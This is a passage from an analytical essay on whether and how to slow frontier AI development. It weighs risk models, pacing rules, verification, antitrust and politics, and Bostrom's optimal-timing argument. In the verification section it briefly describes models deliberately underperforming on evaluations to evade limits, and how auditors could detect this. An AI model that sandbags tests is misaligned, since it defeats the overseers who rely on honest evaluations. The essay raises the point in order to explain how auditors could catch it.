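A monthly limit on risk can also allow a high total. If the industry stayed exactly at Gan's ceiling for 30 months, the total risk would be about 77%, slightly higher than the 75% at full speed. The total is much lower under Gan's policy because the hazard stays far below the ceiling until near the end. A regulator could instead limit the total risk over the whole period, so that a company that used most of its allowance early would have to be safer later.

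### When slowing down backfires

In Gan's model, half of the danger at full speed is transition risk, which comes from each step to a stronger model, and half is state risk, which comes from each month of running the models. A slower schedule has the same steps but more months. If safety research achieved nothing, the AI Futures Project's minimum shares of computing power would raise the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. The rule that only older models may help with research would raise it by 16.8 points, because most of the months it adds come late, when the models are most dangerous.

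The contrast between the two rules also holds under the more common view that safety research achieves something. Gan tried ten versions of how that research might work. Minimum shares lowered the risk in all ten, by 15 to 71 points, while the effect of the older-models rule ranged from a fall of 36 points to a rise of 12. Amodei's waiting period works much like the older-models rule, so its value depends heavily on what safety researchers do during the wait.

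How much a slowdown helps also depends on when safety research is most productive. The AI Futures Project wants most of the extra time to come late, when smarter AI systems could help with alignment. In Gan's main example, a year's pause is most valuable at the very start, because what researchers learn early protects people throughout. If stronger models made safety research three times as productive, and half of the early knowledge became useless, the best time to start the pause would be after 9.2 months, but waiting would improve the result by only about 3 points.

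Slowing down early seems wiser than waiting for the ideal moment. At full speed, three quarters of the total hazard falls in the last three of the 18 months, so a government that agreed to slow down a few months too late would miss most of the benefit.

A pause can also increase risk later, because companies would probably keep buying chips during it and could then advance very quickly once it ended. In Gan's model, this rapid advance is harmless or even helpful, because the company spends less time with each dangerous AI model. But the analysis assumes that a rapid step to a stronger AI model is no riskier than a gradual one, which is doubtful because people have less time to notice a problem when they move fast. Gan's own policy mostly avoids this by repeating the original schedule after the pause instead of speeding it up.

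The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should begin by the time AI can fully automate software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to begin aggressive pacing now, but all want companies to start practising with moderate limits.

### Who has to slow down?

The time available depends on who slows down. Leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Amodei, so a company that stopped for long on its own would soon lose its lead. Anthropic's six weeks may be close to the longest one company can stop without losing its lead, but Gan's cheapest policy needs seven and a half months.

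A rule that slowed all American companies could gain more time. The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese developers are four to eight months behind in capability but would need about a year to catch up if the Americans stopped. Much of their progress comes from copying American methods and from distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. They would have less to copy if American models stopped improving. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead.

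In Gan's model, if China could catch up in six months, development could last only 24 months. Safety research would then have to be at least 72% as productive as assumed (17.2 ÷ 24), up from 57%, for any policy to keep both promises.

Model theft could shorten the lead further. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, considers it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing American companies' model weights. If so, faster American development would also help China. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing capability development while quickly improving security might even give the United States a larger lead later. That is plausible if security does improve during the slowdown, so a rule requiring both a slowdown and security improvements would be better than a delay alone.

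An international agreement could give safeguards years, or possibly decades, more time to develop, because no competitor would be catching up in the meantime. But it would take much longer to negotiate and be much harder to verify.

### Could anyone check?

Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which makes it easier to monitor than most research. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors with extensive access to a company, whistleblower protections and harsh penalties would be enough within one country.

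Auditors would have to watch for companies evading the limits. A company required to use 70% of its computing power to serve customers could ask a friendly customer to generate training data, then buy the data back. The AI Futures Project would therefore stop companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data. A company might also make its models underperform on tests to avoid tighter limits. Auditors could detect this by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks and seeing whether its score jumped. Some progress would continue even under a full pause, because staff could still find ways to run existing models more efficiently.

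Checking another country is harder. The United States and China would have to agree on inspectors and find any secret data centres. They might also need devices attached to network cables to show whether chips were training a model or just running one. If they had not developed such tools in advance, they might have to shut down most of their AI chips to be sure nobody was cheating. This is a strong argument for the request in the employees' letter, since countries can develop the tools before they agree whether to use them.

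*On Restraining AI Development for the Sake of Safety* is fairly pessimistic about both domestic and international rules, though less so about domestic ones. It gives two reasons for hope. AI chips come from a very specific supply chain, which provides leverage, and political will could change dramatically as AI begins to transform people's lives.

### Competition law, Trump and China

American antitrust law limits agreements between competitors to restrict supply, because they can raise prices. An agreement to delay better AI models could fall under the same law even if its purpose was safety. Amodei acknowledged in September that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

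Less than a week later, on 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Praising the same essay is weak evidence of an agreement, and Google's run of releases that autumn does not look like restraint. The suit could still discourage the private talks that a real agreement would need. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) treats the risk as something companies can reduce. A law that made every company wait would avoid most of the problem, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with each other.

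Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected the slowdown, repeating that whoever wins AI wins. Around the same time, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Trump announced plans for an "AI Force" and for an official to lead federal AI policy. But the administration has not opposed every part of Amodei's plan. It set up a channel with China for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei says a White House accord on "super intelligence" encouraged industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators.

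China was hostile too. Alberto reports that Xi Jinping dismissed Amodei's call as a "Cold War playbook", and that Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, saw an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Their suspicion is understandable, because the plan asks China to cooperate on safety while the United States keeps its restrictions on chip exports. This makes sense for Washington, since a larger lead gives American companies more time to be careful. But China would be agreeing to slow down while behind, under rules that helped keep it there. An agreement would probably have to offer China something in return, such as access to chips under inspection or a share in the benefits of the most advanced models.

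### Too weak, or harmful?

Many people who fear AI most think pacing is far too mild. Sanders said that a driver heading for a cliff should hit the brakes, not just ease off the accelerator. Some AI company employees agree. One of them, Google DeepMind software engineer Swante Scholz, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome on the present path. Safety experts quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) argue that Amodei's proposed law would not stop the most dangerous advances.

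thezvi supports most of Amodei's measures but doubts that they have teeth. A company that wanted to could write a risk report that satisfied the law and revealed little. Anthropic itself already has one safety framework for California's law and another that it treats as its real policy. The large companies already test their models, so a duty to test changes little unless somebody can act on a bad result. Amodei's proposal does include government power to block a model, but its value would depend on how clearly the law defined a failure.

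thezvi's deeper objection is to Amodei's reasons for rejecting a full pause. Amodei calls one "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because the benefits are great, and because AI can be built safely. Anthropic would stop, Amodei adds, if it ever came to believe otherwise. But the essay gives little reason to think that AI can be built safely, or that the company would realise in time if it could not. Nor does Amodei say whether a pause would be desirable if every country joined. If the only obstacle is that China might not stop, the right policy is to work hard for a treaty. If Amodei would oppose a pause even with a treaty, everything rests on the claim about safety.

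Others think pacing would do more harm than good. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei writes for pages about making AI trustworthy but doesn't discuss the officials who could switch it off. According to Freedom Bunker, he also repeats the charge that regulation would protect established companies from newcomers. Delay also harms people who would have benefited from AI sooner.

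The choice of rule can answer part of Le Pogam's objection. The AI Futures Project points out that a minimum share of computing power applies to every company equally, and that officials who ignored a violation would be easier to catch. A limit on risk is more open to abuse, because nobody can prove that an assessor's judgement was biased. So a limit on risk could work best under an honest and competent government but might be the worst rule under a corrupt one. That is a good reason to begin with measurable limits and give assessors more discretion only after they have built up a track record.

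None of these measures would slow development much if Trump can veto it. Wiblin calculates that Democrats will have 56 of 100 seats in the new Senate and at least 250 in the House of Representatives. They would need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, which Wiblin thinks is probably possible for an AI bill because some Republicans want one too. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Voters are less divided than Congress. According to Wiblin, 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% think too slowly.

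Wiblin expects more support for narrower measures, such as protecting whistleblowers, reporting incidents to Congress and making companies secure their model weights before they train anything more powerful. The security requirement would delay development for as long as the security work took, without anyone having to vote for a pause.

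## Do the other dangers give a reason to hurry?

An AI system far more capable than people, and reliably on their side, might help to prevent wars, stop pandemics and deflect asteroids. Each year of delay is another year in which one of these catastrophes could happen without such a system to help. This argument for speed doesn't depend on profit or on beating China.

The strength of the argument depends on how large the other dangers are, and on whether we count only catastrophes or also the people who die each year of illness and old age.

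### A break-even test

Imagine that powerful AI can arrive either now or in a year, and that the other dangers end once it has arrived safely. Let p₀ be the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe if it arrives now, and p₁ the chance if it arrives a year later. Let h be the chance that something else causes one during the year of waiting. If AI arrives now, humanity survives with probability 1 − p₀. If it arrives later, humanity has to survive both the year and the AI, so delay lowers the total risk when

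(1 − h)(1 − p₁) > 1 − p₀

For small risks, this is nearly the same as asking whether AI risk falls by more than h.

Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* give a value for h if we spread them evenly over the century:

| Danger | Risk per century | Percentage points per year |
|---|---|---|
| All natural hazards | 0.01% | 0.0001 |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 0.033 |
| Together | 3.4% | 0.034 |

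Ord put the risk from AI at 10%. A year's delay would leave the total risk unchanged if it lowered the risk from AI to about 9.97%. If war and natural hazards were the only other dangers, lowering it to 9.999% would be enough.

Almost all of h comes from engineered pandemics, which AI may be making more likely. If slower AI development also delayed the tools that could help someone design a virus, waiting would add even less risk.

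The same test can show how long to wait. If AI risk starts at 10% and falls by a twentieth of its value each year, the first year of waiting lowers it by half a percentage point. Each later year lowers it by less, and after about 50 years waiting is no longer worthwhile. By then AI risk is below 1%, and the total risk, including the other dangers faced during the wait, is about 2.5%.

### McAleese's calculation

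McAleese made a similar comparison in 2022 but started from a higher risk. Ord assumed in his 10% estimate that people would make a serious effort on safety before powerful AI arrives. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had about a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that alignment research would need about 50 years to bring this close to zero, so each year of research would remove one percentage point. Natural hazards, nuclear war, climate change and other dangers that build up slowly would add about 0.003 points a year, some 300 times less.

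That total leaves out engineered pandemics, which McAleese treats as a transition risk of new technology. Engineered pandemics and Ord's categories of unforeseen and other man-made dangers together carry a risk of about 8% this century, nearly as much as AI. If that risk is spread evenly over the century, a year's delay would add 0.08 percentage points, and a year of alignment research would still remove about 12 times as much.

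However, these dangers might not be spread evenly over time. If a cheap way of making deadly viruses were about to appear, people might want an aligned superintelligence first, to help them through it. McAleese objects that bringing AI forward leaves less time for alignment, which could cancel the benefit. Governments could instead slow the dangerous biology and speed up defences against it, without changing when powerful AI arrives.

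McAleese's figure of one point a year is a guess, and so is the starting figure of 50%. But a year's delay would still pass the test even if the one-point figure were ten times too high.

### When delay fails the test

Ord's figure for nuclear war, 0.1% a century, could be much too low. Using the top of the plausible range for every step from a great-power war to a failed recovery gives a risk of about 1.1% a century. That would lower the break-even point only from 9.97% to 9.96%. Even a risk of 10% a century would lower it only to about 9.88%.

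Which outcome we count matters more. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 2.1% from AI and 9% from all causes together. The other causes add about 0.09 percentage points of risk a year, so to be worthwhile, a year's delay would have to lower AI risk from 2.1% to about 2.01%, a relative reduction of 4%. With Ord's figures for existential catastrophe, a relative reduction of 0.3% was enough. Someone who worries mainly about mass death, and thinks AI is less dangerous than war, has a better reason to hurry.

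A year's delay in which researchers learned nothing would add 0.034 percentage points of risk. A year that lowered AI risk by one point would remove about 30 times as much risk as the delay added, so on Ord's figures delay is worth trying if it has even a 4% chance of helping that much. This assumes that the AI already in use is safe during the delay. In Gan's model it is not, so a month's delay is worthwhile only if the safety gained exceeds the danger from running existing models for another month. If those models carried a risk of 0.5% a year, they would add about 15 times as much risk as all of Ord's other dangers in the table combined.

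A delay could also give the lead to a careless rival. Say that a developer can lower its own AI's risk from 10% to 9% by waiting a year, while a rival's AI would carry a 20% risk. If the rival has a chance q of using that year to get there first, the risk after the delay is

9% + q × 11%

This is more than 10% once q exceeds about 9%. A modest chance of losing the lead can therefore outweigh a year of useful safety work, whereas war and natural disaster barely affect the result. This is a reason to prefer rules that also slow the rival over slowing down unilaterally.

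Finally, powerful AI might not remove the other dangers. If it removed only half of them, the risk added by waiting would halve. If it made war more likely, waiting could also reduce the risk of war. The experts surveyed in mid-2026 did not seem to expect much protection from powerful AI. An aligned AI could give governments excellent advice on avoiding war, but they might ignore it. An AI that could overrule them might end war permanently, though many people would see that as a loss of control.

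### Moving quickly through a dangerous period

Trammell and Aschenbrenner make a case for speed that covers technology as a whole. In their simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, so the risk from any stage of development is the hazard rate at that stage multiplied by the time spent there.

Suppose people can engineer viruses but cannot yet stop them, and the chance of catastrophe during this stage is 0.2% a year. If the stage lasts 50 years, the total chance is about 9.5%. If technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts 25 years and the chance is about 4.9%. If progress stops partway through, the yearly risk continues for ever and catastrophe is eventually certain. Going back to an earlier stage would help only for a while. The world of 1924 may have been safer than today's, but people sent back to it would have to live through the nuclear standoffs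 again.

Speed helps in this model only if the future will be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think growing wealth could make it so. As people grow richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose by dying, so they should be willing to give up more for safety. The hazard would rise as dangerous technologies appeared, then fall as richer societies spent more on controlling them. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and some have found it in pollution.

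In one simulation, the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% a year and rising, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. A sudden ten-year leap in technology removes the risk of those ten years, but raises that chance only to about 65.7%. If the leap carried more than about a 1.1% risk of catastrophe, people would be safer without it.

That is a serious problem for applying the result to AI, where much of the danger may come from the leap. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore also consider transition risk. They let the hazard rise with the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ (the Greek letter zeta). Faster progress also means less time at each stage, so the total risk of getting from one level of technology to another is proportional to

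speed^(ζ − 1)

| Value of ζ | What it means | Effect of doubling the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Speed itself adds no danger | Total risk halves |
| 1 | Each experiment carries a fixed risk, whenever it happens | No change |
| 2 | Experiments are more dangerous when people rush them together | Total risk doubles |

These results assume that safety policy stays fixed. With good policy, faster progress can lower total risk even when ζ is somewhat above 1, because people respond to the greater danger by taking more precautions. A value above 1 seems plausible for AI, since faster development leaves less time to study each generation of models.

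If both kinds of risk are present, the safest speed lies somewhere between standing still and going as fast as possible. For example, let the next stage of development carry a 2% state risk and an 8% transition risk at today's speed, with ζ at 2. At v times today's speed, the total is roughly

2%/v + 8% × v

The total risk is 10% at today's speed and 8% at half that speed. Going even slower would raise the total again, because the state risk would have longer to build up. If the figures for the two kinds of risk were swapped, the safest speed would be twice today's.

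The December 2025 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper concludes that the safest growth rate is typically above zero and "may easily be high". That rate may still be well below the present one, but some readers have taken the paper as a case against slowing AI. *Strategy* (2026), from the business newsletter 2PM, concludes that slowing technological progress usually raises the danger, although it quotes the paper's explanation that faster growth can increase transition risk. *AI acceleration*, from Faster, please!, suggests that slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all.

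In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner list what someone would have to believe for the model to favour faster AI development:

- AI will speed up technology across the board.
- The danger depends mainly on the level of technology, or rises not much faster than in proportion to the speed of progress.
- Policymakers will strike a good balance between consumption and safety.

According to the slides, the result has no bearing on how strictly to regulate AI deployment or whether to slow particular parts of AI development. Someone could accept the whole model and still support the tests and release rules that governments are now considering.

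The third condition is the hardest to believe. In a forum discussion of an earlier version, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman objected that states take dangerous risks out of fear of their rivals, and that growing richer does not remove that fear. The race between AI companies is similar, because some of the richest firms in the world say they cannot risk slowing down alone. A forum *Summary* of the philosopher David Thorstad's work describes a different objection, that the earlier model tied risk to consumption, whereas the worst dangers probably come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think their newer model, which ties risk to technology, meets this objection.

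They also give an example in which speed is disastrous. If safeguards improve only with time, however fast technology advances, then technology can advance faster than the safeguards, and a large enough acceleration can turn a good chance of survival into certain catastrophe. AI safety may be partly like this, because some experiments take months and laws take years to pass, however quickly the models improve.

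### Counting only people now alive

Ordinary deaths give a much stronger reason to hurry. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only what would be best for people who already exist. About 170,000 of them die every day. A superintelligence that worked as intended might cure their diseases and reverse ageing.

Critics of AI development often compare it to Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks death for no good reason. Bostrom instead compares it to surgery on a patient with severe heart disease, who may die on the operating table but will certainly die before long without an operation. The patient might accept a high risk, but might also wait if a better surgeon were about to become available.

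The first calculation allows only two choices, to launch superintelligence now or never. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for ever, they would live about 1,400 more years. With a chance x that the launch kills everyone, launching gives a longer expected life if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. That limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence extended the remaining 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 33%.

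Now-or-never is also an unrealistic choice. A patient who would accept a 90% risk if this were the last chance of surgery would be foolish to accept it today if waiting a year could halve it. Bostrom's second model therefore lets people choose when to launch, with the risk falling by a fixed share each year. The formula in the paper's appendix gives these waiting times:

| Risk if launched now | Falls 1% a year | Falls 5% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year |
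|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 1.6 years |
| 20% | No wait | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9 years | 9 years | 4 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 18 years | 14 years | 5 years |

Waits are longest when safety improves at a moderate rate. If it improves very fast, people soon have most of the benefit of waiting, and if it hardly improves, waiting gains them little.

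If the risk is 10% and falls by 5% a year, launching at once is best in Bostrom's model. The break-even test gave a wait of about 50 years for the same risk and progress. The results differ because waiting is more dangerous in Bostrom's model, where each person has a 2.5% chance of dying each year. That is more than 70 times the 0.034% yearly chance of existential catastrophe from Ord's other dangers.

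That 2.5% is too high for short delays. Bostrom gives everyone the same yearly chance of death, chosen to match an average of 40 years left. In fact most people are fairly young, and 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's population. The model's rule is to launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which safety improves. If safety improves by 10% a year, people should launch at a risk of about 19% when m₀ is 2.5%, but should wait until it is about 6% when m₀ is 0.75%. The death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, so the correction matters most for delays of a few years, which is what most pacing proposals involve.

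Even with the lower death rate, a year's delay does far more harm by this measure than by the first. To be worthwhile, it would have to lower a 10% AI risk to about 9.4%, rather than only to 9.97%. Anyone who cares mainly about people now alive, and expects AI to cure ageing soon after it arrives, therefore has a real reason to hurry, though almost entirely because of illness and old age rather than war or natural disaster.

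### Why the later models accept less risk

Bostrom then adjusts the model to reflect that most people care less about benefits in the distant future than about losing their lives soon. If people discount the future by 3% a year, the now-or-never limit falls from 97% to about 44%, because centuries of extra life count for much less. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the limit rises to about 72%.

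People also tend to value the first extra decades of life more than the last. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once, even though the average number of years would not change. People with this preference would wait longer and launch at a lower risk, though not a dramatically lower one.

Other economists find much less willingness to accept the risk. Growiec and Prettner consider a planner who weighs extinction against faster economic growth. With a realistic aversion to risk, the planner may refuse transformative AI altogether unless the risk can be reduced to zero. Much of the disagreement with Bostrom is about which benefit AI would bring. Beyond a certain point, more wealth adds little to a good life, whereas the longer lives Bostrom considers directly offset the risk of dying.

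Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of the cases the paper considers, even with no weight on future generations. This is because, by usual estimates of what people will pay to stay alive, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person. Such spending could make AI safer without delaying its benefits to people who are dying.

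### Fast to the harbour, then a pause

In Bostrom's more detailed models, safety research speeds up once the system is finished, because researchers can then test the system itself, rather than only its weaker predecessors, and use its abilities in their work. Bostrom assumes a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, and then a long slowdown as the remaining problems get harder.

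This leads to the advice "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing AGI quickly, then pausing before deploying it fully. The best pause is often a few months or a few years. In some cases people should speed up the early stage, to reach the productive period sooner without waiting too long overall.

Bostrom adds safety tests, so that the length of the pause can depend on the results. Researchers test the system each time they have cut its risk by a fifth, and it fails with a probability equal to its remaining risk. A system with an 80% risk will usually fail. But a system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time, so a single pass does little to distinguish them. These tests can keep people from launching a terrible system, but they are poor evidence that a system is safe.

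The advice has two weaknesses. First, the catastrophe in these models can happen only at launch, which Bostrom acknowledges is a simplification. A company that paused before release would still be running its AGI internally, and the break-in at Hugging Face showed that running a system internally can be dangerous too. The pause is therefore safe only if the company can contain the system while studying it.

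Second, a company that hurries to build powerful AI may not be able to pause before deploying it. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up some of its lead, because this needs no new regulator and ends when a rival catches up. But leads are already short, and if every developer follows the advice to hurry, several may build powerful AI at nearly the same time, leaving little time to pause. An agreement to pause would have to be in place before any of them succeeded.

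Bostrom warns that such agreements can go wrong too. A government might exempt its armed forces, which would move the most dangerous work out of public view. A pause that came too early might look pointless and make people less willing to pause again when it mattered. A pause could also become permanent if each generation of healthy officials put off the launch a little longer. These are good reasons to give a pause clear conditions for ending.

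### Future generations, consent and who gains

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calls the paper's position abhorrent under present circumstances. One of his complaints is that it leaves out future generations, which Bostrom's earlier work did much to bring into the subject. Including them greatly changes the answer, because a year's delay deprives some people now alive of the chance of a much longer life, while extinction kills everyone now alive and prevents all later generations from existing. Bostrom's 2003 paper showed that even very long delays could in theory be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

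Bostrom presents the new paper as one perspective among several and says it does not by itself support any policy. Häggström replies that researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, especially if policymakers may act on it. Many people now alive also care about those who will come after them. Bostrom considers concern for others, but argues that grandparents' wish to protect their grandchildren roughly cancels out young people's wish to save their parents and grandparents. Nothing similar offsets concern for people not yet born, since they have no wishes of their own.

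Consent is a harder problem for the surgery comparison. A surgeon asks the patient first, but a company that launched superintelligence would put eight billion people at risk, most of them without being asked. Häggström thinks that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, and proposes requiring the consent of a solid majority of the world's population instead. He expects that most people would reject even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a chance of living to 1,000. He gives no survey evidence for this. People with a fatal illness might answer differently, and they have not consented to a delay either. But a delay leaves later choices open and extinction is irreversible, so it seems reasonable to require much more agreement for a launch than for a delay.

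The gains and losses would also fall unevenly. By Bostrom's formula, someone with a 5% chance of dying this year should accept a risk of about 32% if safety improves by 10% a year. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that superintelligence is supposed to provide, so would at first gain almost no safety from hurrying. Bostrom notes that if policy gave extra weight to the worst off, who are more often old, sick or poor, the best launch date would probably be earlier. But he assumes that they would receive the treatments, and leaves aside how the benefits of a successful launch would be divided between countries, or between the developers and everyone else. If the poor shared the danger of extinction but had to wait decades for the medicine, hurrying would be a much worse trade-off for them.

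Better medicine could also reduce the number of people who die while waiting. Bostrom considers what would happen if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, without AGI. Most people now alive could then expect to survive a 50-year delay, with a smaller risk of dying than they now face over ten years. Specialised AI might help find such treatments, so a government could speed up research on ageing while slowing the development of superintelligence.
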